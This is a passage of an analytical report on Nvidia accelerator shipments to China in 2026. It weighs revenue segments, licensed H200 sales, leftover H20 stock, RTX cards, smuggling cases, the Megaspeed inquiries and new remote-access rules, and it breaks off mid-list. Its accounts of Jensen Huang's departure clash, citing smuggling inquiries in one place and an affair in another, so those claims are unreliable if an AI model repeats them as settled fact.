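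The accounts set a tighter limit on sales to Singapore. Nvidia received only $2.6 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 from all customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China, so distributors based in Singapore cannot have bought more than that. The total also includes customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and the rest of the world. The limit covers only Nvidia's direct sales. If a Singaporean company bought servers from an American manufacturer and sent them on to China, the chips would appear under the United States.

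Nvidia knows something about where its products go after the first sale. It uses purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data to estimate how much revenue comes from its largest indirect customers. It does not publish such an estimate for China.

### Where Nvidia records RTX cards

Nvidia divides its revenue by market into Data Center and Edge Computing. It reported $107.6 billion for the October 2026 quarter from Data Center, which covers both processors and networking equipment. Edge Computing brought in the remaining $8.2 billion, 42% more than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

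Edge Computing covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and equipment for mobile networks. In early 2026, it replaced separate lines for gaming, professional graphics, cars and other products (Our World in Data, 2026). Since then, the published figures have combined gaming and workstation cards.

Nvidia therefore normally records revenue from GeForce and RTX workstation cards under Edge Computing. If IDC counts the cards that server makers install, its total includes cards that are not in Nvidia's Data Center revenue. Nvidia could ship hundreds of thousands of cards this way and still correctly report almost no data center revenue from China.

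It is harder to tell where Nvidia counts the cards it makes for servers. Nvidia also divides the company into two segments, Graphics, which includes GeForce and RTX workstation chips, and Compute & Networking. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Graphics revenue was $15.0 billion worldwide and Edge Computing revenue was $13.6 billion. Even if all Edge Computing revenue came from graphics products, the remaining $1.4 billion of Graphics revenue would have to be in Data Center. The true amount is larger, because Edge Computing includes automotive products, which belong to Compute & Networking. A year earlier, Graphics revenue was smaller than Edge Computing revenue, so the overlap between Graphics and Data Center has probably grown.

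RTX Pro server cards are a likely explanation, though Nvidia does not identify the products. If so, an RTX card can fall under either heading, depending on the version or the customer. Nvidia has repeatedly left data center processors for China out of its forecasts, which suggests that it counts most RTX cards sold there, if there are many, under Edge Computing.

Nvidia credits strong sales of workstation products for the growth of Edge Computing in the July 2026 quarter, and reports that consumer PC sales slowed because memory and complete systems had become expensive. This would fit a growing use of RTX cards for AI, but the growth was worldwide, and Nvidia does not say how much of it came from China.

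However, RTX cards cannot plausibly account for all of Nvidia's revenue from China. In the July 2026 quarter, customers based in China spent $7.9 billion, more than Nvidia's worldwide Edge Computing revenue of $7.2 billion. Even if these customers bought half of all Edge Computing products, which would be a very high share, they would have spent $3.6 billion on them and up to $0.9 billion on H200s, leaving at least $3.4 billion for other Data Center products.

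The increase from the previous quarter supports the same conclusion. Revenue from China rose by $3.3 billion, while Edge Computing revenue grew by only $0.8 billion worldwide and H200 sales added at most $0.9 billion. Unless Chinese customers bought a much larger share of Edge Computing products than before, at least $1.6 billion of the increase came from something else.

Some of it may be networking equipment. Some may be accelerators in servers that Chinese manufacturers built for customers abroad, or that Chinese companies installed in their own foreign data centers. Nvidia's China figure would include these accelerators, but IDC's count probably would not. Nvidia doesn't break down its China revenue by product, so its accounts don't show how much each category contributed.

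### Forecasts and the size of the loss

Nvidia expects revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the quarter to January 2027, which will have 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. It is "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China", according to its release in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia made the same assumption in its three previous forecasts, starting with the one for the April 2026 quarter.

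Nvidia can assume zero sales in a forecast and still make some, as it did in the July 2026 quarter, when it shipped some H200s. Sales of that size make little difference to a forecast with a margin of error of $3.9 billion in either direction. The assumption covers only data center processors and systems, so Nvidia can still expect revenue in China from gaming cards, workstation cards and networking equipment.

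It is also unclear what "from China" means in the forecasts. If Nvidia used the customer's headquarters, as it does in its revenue by country, the forecasts would also assume no sales of accelerators for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. That would be hard to reconcile with the $7.9 billion in the July quarter, so Nvidia more likely means products it ships to China.

Losing H20 sales was serious for Nvidia in early 2025 but would matter much less now. H20s provided 10% of its revenue in the April 2025 quarter. Including the $2.5 billion of H20s it could not ship, orders for that quarter came to $7.1 billion, which would be about 6% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion of revenue in the October 2026 quarter. The $7.1 billion is a high estimate of normal quarterly demand for the H20, because customers rushed to buy before the cutoff.

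Jensen Huang's estimate of the Chinese market, $50 billion, is far higher. Huang was chief executive when he gave it but has since stepped down, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The estimate is of what Chinese customers might buy if Nvidia could offer competitive products, not what they once spent on the H20. Huang was also arguing against the restrictions, which gave him an interest in a high estimate.

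If the $50 billion is a yearly amount and Nvidia could win all of it, it would equal 38% of the company's revenue in fiscal 2025 but only about 12% of the roughly $424 billion that Nvidia is on course to earn in fiscal 2027. In any case, not all of it can count as a loss, because Chinese companies were already buying many accelerators from Huawei and others, and Beijing would probably have encouraged them to do so even without American restrictions.

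Nvidia can also sell other customers some of the chips that China does not buy. In August 2026 it reported that supply constraints were limiting its shipments, so at least some of the manufacturing capacity that Chinese orders would have used was producing chips for other customers. Redirecting sales worked badly for the H20, but it should work better for chips that customers everywhere want. The longer-term harm to Nvidia may come through software. Nvidia warns investors that demand for its products could fall if developers run openly available AI models mainly on competitors' chips, and Chinese companies that switch to Huawei have a reason to adapt their models to its Ascend chips.

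## Chips Nvidia was allowed to sell

Five groups of Nvidia products could legally have gone into Chinese servers in the first half of 2026: H200s sold under licence, H20s left over from 2025, RTX Pro workstation cards, GeForce gaming cards, and weaker data center cards. The H200 is the best documented, but it can account for only about 5% of IDC's 678,000 units. RTX cards could account for much more, but the evidence is mostly indirect.

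The table lists typical products from each group. A card's memory size limits how large a model it can hold, and its memory bandwidth largely determines how fast it can generate answers. The rating is the "total processing performance" used in the American rules.

| Product | Memory | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Rating | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 | 15,800 | $27,000 |
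| H20 | 96 GB | 4.0 | 2,368 | $10,000 to $15,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000D (made for China) | unconfirmed | 1.4 | unconfirmed | $7,000 |
| RTX Pro 5000 | 48 GB | 1.3 | 4,100 | $4,500 |
| GeForce RTX 5090 D V2 (made for China) | 24 GB | 1.3 | 4,750 | $2,300 |
| L20 | 48 GB | 0.9 | 1,900 | no list price |
| T4 | 16 GB | 0.3 | 1,000 | no list price |

The prices come from press reports and shops in 2024 and 2025, before memory became much more expensive. Large customers may have paid less. For its RTX cards, Nvidia advertises a 4-bit speed that relies on skipping half of the multiplications. The ratings in the table are half that speed, multiplied by four.

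### H200s: approved, ordered and delivered

The United States approved H200 sales to China months before any chips arrived. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese companies to buy them, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-July, a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to have received approval for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips.

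China was slower to allow the sales. Each purchase needs separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. On 20 May, chief financial officer Colette Kress said on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had not yet earned anything from its H200 licences.

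Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department gave the first official confirmation of deliveries on 14 July, when he told a congressional committee that "very few" H200s had shipped. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that this covered both mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler was speaking of "H200s and equivalents", so the count may have included AMD chips.

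Larger deliveries followed that summer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) cites an 18 August Financial Times report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks". A few other Chinese companies expected similar shipments.

These quantities are easy to confuse with the much larger numbers that customers ordered or the US government approved:

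| Stage | Reported quantity | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies for 2026 | more than 2 million | December 2025 |
| Approved by the United States | up to 100,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent | August 2026 |
| Held by Nvidia, largely for Chinese customers | about 500,000 | August 2026 |
| Delivered to mainland China and Hong Kong | "very few" | 14 July 2026 |
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent in mainland China | about 20,000 | 18 August 2026 |

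Reuters reported the order figure on 31 December 2025, citing unnamed sources. Orders placed before either government had settled its conditions were not firm sales. If each of the roughly 10 companies cleared by May had a limit of 100,000 chips, American approvals would have covered about a million, but only the limits for ByteDance and Tencent are known. Those two companies had received about a tenth of their combined allowance by mid-August.

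The 500,000 chips that Nvidia reportedly held would be worth $13.5 billion at $27,000 each. Nvidia took a charge of only $0.4 billion for surplus H200 stock and purchase commitments, so it evidently expected to sell most of the chips, in China or elsewhere. Chips in Nvidia's own stock are not shipments to China, even if it made them for Chinese customers.

Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect demand for domestic chips. Regulators told them they could send the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. But according to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them. Analysts told the Associated Press that Huawei's Ascend 950 series was by some measures roughly comparable to the H200 (ABC News), which may have made Beijing more willing to reject the H200.

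### The upper limit on H200 units

Nvidia's revenue gives a firmer upper limit on H200 sales to China than the reports of deliveries do. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to customers based in China were less than $890 million, or 1% of data center revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

Nvidia does not publish a price for the H200. The same December Reuters report put the price for Chinese customers at around $27,000 a chip, with discounts depending on volume. A board of eight would cost about 1.5 million yuan, nearly the same price per chip. At $27,000 each, $890 million would buy about 33,000 H200s, or 4.9% of IDC's count.

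A different price would not change the conclusion. At $20,000 the limit is 44,500 chips, or 6.6% of the count, and at $30,000 it is about 29,700, or 4.4%. For H200s to make up all 678,000 units, Nvidia would have had to sell them for about $1,300 each.

The 33,000 is also an upper limit for IDC's half-year. Nvidia had no H200 revenue from China before 20 May, so all of the sales fell between then and 26 July, and IDC's period covers only about six of those nearly ten weeks.

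The true number for January to June is probably far below 33,000. Kessler was still describing the quantity as trivial in mid-July, which would have been unlikely if most of the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received had arrived by the end of June. All 20,000 would have brought in about $540 million, or 0.6% of quarterly data center revenue, so Nvidia could have booked them all by 26 July without exceeding its "less than 1%" figure. Some may not have reached their buyers until August.

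Two other reasons to expect IDC's count to be lower involve geography and timing. Nvidia's statement refers to customers based in China, so it could include chips delivered to Hong Kong, which IDC may not count as part of China. And if IDC counts an accelerator only when a finished server ships, an H200 that Nvidia sold in June could appear in IDC's figures for the second half of the year.

### H20s left over from 2025

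H20s could well be among the 678,000 accelerators if companies had kept large stocks of them. The H20's 96 GB of memory and high bandwidth make it useful for running models, and chips that had entered China before the April 2025 cutoff did not need another export licence to go into a server there. IDC could have counted them in 2026 if the finished servers shipped that year.

New sales under licence were tiny. By 27 August 2025, a few Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them (Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025)). According to the summary site VectorShift, H20 sales were about $50 million in the following quarter because large orders "never materialized". In total, Nvidia earned roughly $60 million under those licences, equivalent to 4,000 to 6,000 chips at $10,000 to $15,000 each.

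Nvidia's accounts for 2026 also suggest that it was not selling off its old H20 stock. Large sales of written-down chips would normally have reversed part of the earlier charge, as H20 sales outside China did in the July 2025 quarter, according to Fortune (2025). But Nvidia recorded no H20 charge or reversal in the first quarter of fiscal 2027 and only an "insignificant" amount in the second.

The remaining possible source is H20s that distributors and server makers already had in stock. IDC's count for early 2026 includes about 645,000 units beyond the maximum number of H200s. In the quarter to April 2025, when buying was heavy, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, or about 310,000 to 460,000 chips. To supply all 645,000 units, companies would have had to keep 1.4 to 2.1 times as many H20s as Nvidia sold that quarter and leave them unused until 2026, despite a shortage of AI chips.

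Some unused stock is still possible. Chinese regulators questioned the security of the H20 in July 2025, which may have led companies to delay installing chips they had already bought. Server makers also had reason to keep spare chips for repairs. Tens of thousands of leftover H20s would be plausible, but a claim of hundreds of thousands would need direct evidence, such as a server maker's stock records.

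The H20 may also have been a smaller part of IDC's earlier counts than its prominence suggests. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2025. The H20s it sold in the April quarter would make up only 25% to 38% of that total. The share would be higher if some H20s sold in late 2024 were delivered in servers the following year. It would also be higher if H20s were priced below $10,000 each, though that is hard to reconcile with press reports.

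Nvidia had expected much larger H20 sales. It estimated that the restrictions would cost it $8 billion in H20 revenue in the July 2025 quarter, according to the investment site Alpha Spread. At the same range of prices, that would have been roughly 530,000 to 800,000 chips in three months. IDC's figure of 678,000 units in the first half of 2026 would have been ordinary for the H20 if sales had continued, but they had almost stopped.

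New Hopper sales were also too small to explain the roughly one million Nvidia shipments that IDC's figures imply for the second half of 2025. VectorShift puts worldwide Hopper revenue at about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Even if all of that revenue had come from H20s sold to China at $10,000 each, it would have amounted to only 200,000 chips.

### RTX Pro cards

Nvidia designs RTX Pro cards for engineers, designers and other workstation users, but server makers can also use them to run AI models. They are much cheaper than the H20 and have enough memory for many models. Their main weakness is that they exchange data over general-purpose connections. The dedicated links between H20s or H200s in the same server are several times as fast. The slower connections are less of a problem when each card can hold a whole model than when a company trains a large model across thousands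 of chips.

The standard RTX Pro 6000, with 96 GB of memory, has a rating of about 8,000, which is ordinarily too high for sale to China without a licence. Nvidia therefore made a reduced version, the RTX Pro 6000D. Reuters reported in August 2025 that restrictions from that April set a memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, and that the 6000D had 1,398. Smaller models such as the RTX Pro 5000 are under the performance limit without changes and, as workstation cards, could be sold to most Chinese customers without an American licence.

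The 6000D was meant to sell in large numbers. Before its release, JPMorgan expected Nvidia to make about 1.5 million in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected 2 million. Half of JPMorgan's forecast would exceed IDC's entire count for the first half of 2026.

In September 2025, Reuters reported that large Chinese companies showed little interest in the 6000D, which cost about 50,000 yuan ($7,000). The Financial Times reported the same week that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told leading technology companies to stop testing and ordering it. The production forecasts therefore cannot be used as estimates of sales.

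It is unclear how fully companies followed the instruction, or for how long. The Financial Times report concerned the 6000D and large technology companies, and did not show a ban on every RTX Pro card for universities, small cloud providers and other businesses.

In May 2026, Nvidia's Colette Kress described demand for Blackwell workstation products as "robust", but the company does not report how many of these cards went to China or into servers.

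Jensen Huang's comments about China are also consistent with a count made up largely of RTX cards. According to Tom's Hardware, Huang told investors that Nvidia's market share in China had fallen from 95% to zero, while IDC put it at 34%. Both could be right if Huang meant only advanced data center chips such as the H20 and H200, and IDC also counted workstation cards in servers. But Huang would probably have left out smuggled chips too, so his remark does not show which products IDC counted.

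### GeForce cards in servers

Nvidia sells several GeForce gaming cards in China without a licence. The most powerful in early 2026 was the RTX 5090 D V2, whose rating of about 4,750 is just under the limit of 4,800. It costs roughly a third as much as an RTX Pro 6000D, which makes it a cheap source of computing power for many calculations on small AI models.

The GeForce card's 24 GB of memory severely limits the models it can run. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 35 GB before any working data. It could fit on one RTX Pro 5000 but would have to be split across at least two GeForce cards. Larger models would need many more cards, and the slow links between the cards would make the models run more slowly. GeForce cards suit small models, image generation and individual research projects better than the main services of a large internet company.

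Nvidia also discourages the use of GeForce cards in servers. Since 2017, its GeForce software licence has prohibited use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. Smaller Chinese companies may ignore this term, but a large server maker that depends on Nvidia for other products has reason to comply.

IDC probably counts even fewer gaming cards because its server definitions exclude gaming PCs and cards added after a server is sold. Many companies that use gaming cards for AI presumably buy them from dealers and do the installation themselves. GeForce cards could therefore be common in Chinese AI computing but make up a modest part of IDC's total.

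### Older and weaker data center cards

Nvidia also has data center cards that were never fast enough to need a licence, and others that it designed to stay under the limits. The T4, released in 2018, uses only 70 watts and runs small models for tasks such as speech recognition and video analysis. The L20, designed for China after the 2023 rules, has a rating of about 1,900 and 48 GB of memory. The smaller L2 has 24 GB. These products fit the description "data center AI chip" better than a gaming card does.

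The American rules restrict the L4, even though it uses only 72 watts, because its performance is high for the size of its chip.

Nvidia's statement about Hopper sales doesn't cover the L20 or the T4, which belong to other generations. But its forecasts assume no revenue from data center processors in China, and Nvidia would have little reason to assume this if it regularly sold hundreds of thousands of L20s there. It could, however, leave out a small number of sales without affecting the forecast much.

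Old stock could add to the number, as it could for the H20. A server maker might still be using up T4s or L20s that it bought years earlier, and each would count as one accelerator despite its low performance. But newer RTX cards offer much more computing power, and Chinese chipmakers compete directly in this part of the market.

### Whether RTX cards could fill the gap

RTX cards could in principle account for most of the 645,000 units that were not H200s. At $7,000 each, 645,000 cards would have cost buyers about $4.5 billion, equal to one third of Nvidia's worldwide Edge Computing revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027. At $2,300 each, they would have cost about $1.5 billion, or 11% of that revenue. Nvidia would have received somewhat less, because these prices include taxes and the margins of card makers and dealers.

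The more expensive version is harder to believe because Edge Computing's worldwide revenue rose by roughly $3 billion from the first half of fiscal 2026, less than the $4.5 billion that new sales of RTX Pro 6000Ds would have added. The 6000D did not exist a year earlier, so older Chinese sales cannot explain the difference unless the new card replaced other models. But consumer sales weakened, so workstation sales could have grown by more than the segment as a whole, and Nvidia may record some server cards under Data Center. A mix of 6000Ds and cheaper cards would fit the revenue increase more easily.

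This calculation shows only that the volume is financially possible. Whether Chinese companies bought that many RTX cards and put them in servers is a separate question, which several kinds of evidence could settle:

- IDC could publish its count by model, or the average price of the Nvidia accelerators in it. An average of a few thousand dollars would point strongly to RTX cards.
- Public purchase tenders often specify the model and number of cards. They would be most useful for universities, government bodies and telecoms companies, since internet companies mostly buy privately.
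- Customs records could show a rise in imports of graphics cards, but the published categories combine them with other computer equipment and do not name models. Invoices or shipping records would be better.
- Sales records from server makers and dealers could show how many cards left the factory inside servers and how many went to gamers, designers or companies that installed the cards themselves.

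Model numbers and evidence of installation would both be needed. Invoices alone would not be enough, because a card sold to a Chinese distributor could end up in a workstation.

A shortage of permitted cards in late 2026 suggests that Chinese companies relied on them to some extent. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that two routes to Nvidia computing power, renting it abroad and buying compliant cards, were both "running short". The article shows an RTX Pro 5500 workstation card, so the compliant cards probably include the RTX Pro line. The shortage also suggests that the Chinese instruction of September 2025 had not ended all purchases of such cards.

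Restrictions on rentals may have made the shortage worse. Nvidia's partners abroad faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese use, according to Downing. Companies that could no longer rent enough capacity had more reason to buy cards for use in China. Supply was also tight. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028. With too few components for its most expensive systems, it had little reason to prioritize cheaper cards.

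The shortage did not stop worldwide sales altogether. Edge Computing revenue kept growing in the October 2026 quarter, although price increases may account for part of that growth. The November shortage also does not show how many cards Chinese companies received between January and June. It could have followed heavy sales, or few cards may ever have been available.

No permitted product is documented as a large part of IDC's count. In the table, "plausible" means the product could have made up a large part of the count without contradicting the known sales or rules. "Unsupported" means the evidence is missing or suggests that it did not.

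| Product | American legal status, January to June 2026 | Evidence of volume | As a large part of the 678,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Licence required | Small deliveries documented, with a limit of about 33,000 chips at the reported price | Unsupported |
| H20 | Licence required for new exports | Almost no new sales, and the amount of leftover stock is unknown | Unsupported |
| RTX Pro cards | Models under the limits needed no licence for most buyers | Strong worldwide workstation sales and a later shortage of permitted cards in China, but no Chinese sales figures | Plausible |
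| GeForce cards in servers | Models under the limits needed no licence for most buyers | No count of cards sold inside Chinese servers | Plausible, but less likely than RTX Pro |
| L20, L2, T4 and similar data center cards | Models under the limits needed no licence for most buyers | No sales figures, and Nvidia's forecasts suggest that sales were small | Unsupported |

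## Chips that reached China without a licence

IDC did not say whether its 678,000 units include banned chips such as the B200 and B300. Smugglers have sent restricted Nvidia chips to China, but nearly all the public evidence about quantities dates from 2025 or earlier. It suggests tens of thousands of chips per half-year, possibly more than 100,000. These would be a noticeable part of IDC's total, but not most of it, if IDC counted them all, and it probably missed many.

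### American prosecutions

In the best-established case, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Some chips went to mainland China and some to Hong Kong and other places. Because the $160 million includes failed attempts, it is unclear how many chips arrived. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong in the same investigation, but the guilty pleas do not cover them.

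The other cases are all allegations. The largest became public in March 2026, when prosecutors charged a co-founder of an American server manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million of these servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The department does not say how many of the others went there.

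A Florida indictment alleges that four people exported 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Law enforcement stopped two further exports, a shipment of ten supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s.

On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian business owner whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China (U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026)). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026).

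Two more cases add little to the volume. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips for China. The Daily Signal reports that the attempted order was for 750 servers at about $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, and that the purchases appeared to have failed by February 2024. Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro had alerted the authorities. In August 2025, prosecutors also charged two people connected with a company called ALX Solutions. Nvidia said the case showed that "smuggling is a nonstarter", according to Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*.

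The table converts the dollar amounts into rough numbers of chips, assuming $30,000 for each chip and its share of the server. The failed order for 750 servers supports that assumption, as it averaged about $227,000 a server, or $28,000 per chip if each server held eight.

| Defendants | Amount that reached China, or allegedly did | Period | Rough number of chips | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
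| Hsu and Hao Global | $160 million or more, including failed attempts and other destinations | October 2024 to May 2025 | 5,300 | Guilty pleas |
| Liaw, Chang and Sun | $510 million or more | April to May 2025 | 17,000 | Charged |
| Lui | more than $300 million | 2023 to 2024 | 10,000 | Charged |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen | 400 A100s | October 2024 to January 2025 | 400 | Charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | none, as the order failed | until February 2024 | 0 | Charged |

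These cases total about 33,000 chips over more than two years, or 5% of the units IDC counted in six months. If all $2.5 billion of the servers in the largest case had gone to China, the total would be about 99,000 chips, or 15%. Most of the dollar amounts are minimums, and a lower price per chip would also raise the totals. At $20,000 per chip, the 99,000 would become about 148,000.

The Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations by mid-November 2026, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The cases above involve 16 people and one company, so they are probably the same six investigations.

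None of the quantities in these cases is for the first half of 2026. The latest alleged shipments with a stated value took place in May 2025, which falls in the period IDC used for comparison. Smuggling may have continued since then. Prosecutors charged Lui about two years after the last shipments alleged in that case, so a case about early 2026 might not become public until 2028.

The cases also provide no firm evidence about Blackwell chips. The Justice Department names only A100s, H100s and H200s. In the two cases with the largest dollar amounts, it refers only to servers with controlled GPUs.

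Servers that reached China may be missing from IDC's figure for the country. In the largest case, the manufacturer's records allegedly named the Southeast Asian company as the final user. If IDC relies on such records, it would have counted the servers as shipments to Southeast Asia.

### The Megaspeed inquiries

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based cloud company that Nvidia named as an official partner. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology. At $30,000 per chip, that would be about 67,000 accelerators, spread over several years.

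American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department has said how many chips it believes are missing.

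YAC News' *Jensen Huang quits Nvidia as smuggling and espionage inquiries widen* (2026) reported on 13 November that federal prosecutors in Manhattan were examining whether companies linked to that chief executive, who has since left, had smuggled Nvidia technology to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged it.

Singapore police found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. They issued a warning for knowingly giving inaccurate information about the executive's role, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

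Megaspeed describes its business as "legitimate and lawful". It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A reliable census could settle whether chips are missing if the firm can compare the serial numbers with sales records. It would be less useful for showing when any missing chips left.

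In May 2025, Jensen Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (YAC News). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. CBS News reported Huang's resignation as chief executive on 12 November 2026 (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*), and the board reinstated him on 23 November. No one has accused him of a crime. President Trump welcomed the reinstatement but urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into export-control compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

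The same week, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and several related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them any product covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse one. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) notes that the seven new entries include Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba.

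The listing does not establish that the companies smuggled chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not claim that any diversion took place. Megaspeed's chips could also have served Chinese customers through rentals, without leaving Malaysia or Singapore. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar advance payments linked to rentals of AI computing.

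June 2025, when Nvidia banned Megaspeed, is the most important date for IDC's count. If Nvidia enforced the ban, Megaspeed would have received few new chips from Nvidia in the first half of 2026, and any chips it sent to China in that period would have come mainly from older stock or other suppliers.

Other inquiries in the region are under way. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* mentions charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 accelerators, or 1% of IDC's count.

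### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so researchers have tried to estimate the rest. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because the researchers worked largely from press reports, which are incomplete and can overlap.

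A Financial Times investigation published in July 2025 found that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government tightened its rules that April. The investigation used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. The B200 was the most popular product, and a machine with eight of them cost about $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 B200s. The total number of chips would be higher if many were older and cheaper.

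Neither estimate covers 2026, so the table shows how many chips would have arrived in six months if smuggling had continued at the same rate. It treats "several hundred thousand" as 400,000.

| Estimate | Original period | Chips in six months at the same rate | Compared with 678,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank, low | 2024 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Financial Times | three months in 2025 | 33,000 | 5% |
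| Think tank, median | 2024 | 70,000 | 10% |
| Think tank, high | 2024 | 200,000 | 29% |

Smuggling in early 2026 could have been above or below these rates. Chinese companies had lost access to new H20s and were short of AI chips, which gave smugglers more customers. But the United States had increased enforcement, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Chinese customs officers were checking more closely for Nvidia chips at ports. To supply all 678,000 units, smugglers would have had to bring in more than three times the high estimate.

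The percentages also hold only if IDC counted every smuggled chip. If it counted only half of them, the median estimate would account for about 5% of its figure. Smuggling could therefore explain little of IDC's count even if it is a serious problem for export controls.

### Resale prices

Black market prices for a rack of B300s in China had risen to $2.8 million by November 2026, according to Downing. That would be $350,000 per chip if the rack is a server with eight B300s, or about $39,000 if it is a full cabinet with 72. The eight-chip server seems more likely, because $39,000 would be close to or below what buyers in other countries pay. At $350,000, a B300 in China would cost nearly six times as much as a B200 did in mid-2025.

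Such a price is good evidence that the chips are scarce. Some Chinese companies want them enough to pay several times the normal price, without a warranty or support from Nvidia. This also undermines the argument that Nvidia lost sales in China because companies there no longer wanted its products. Part of the price pays sellers for the risk of arrest or seizure, and some of the increase may reflect the higher cost of memory worldwide.

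The price does not show how many chips sellers delivered. It could rise because stricter enforcement reduced supply, in which case fewer chips were arriving, or because demand grew faster than supply, in which case sales might have increased. A few desperate buyers can also set a very high price in a market with almost no sales.

The number of completed sales at each price would be more informative, because sellers can advertise the same server several times or offer one they do not have. The November price also comes more than four months after the end of IDC's period, and by then it had become harder for Chinese companies to access foreign data centers.

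### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can rent time on B300 servers in other countries, so reports of Chinese companies training models on Blackwell chips do not prove smuggling. IDC's China figure probably leaves out these servers.

Under American rules, an exporter already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company planned to install them elsewhere. But a cloud company from another country could generally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the government wanted to stop customers from using foreign data centres to get around its limits on chip shipments.

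The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data center that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the details:

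- data centers that already provide such services must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to continue;
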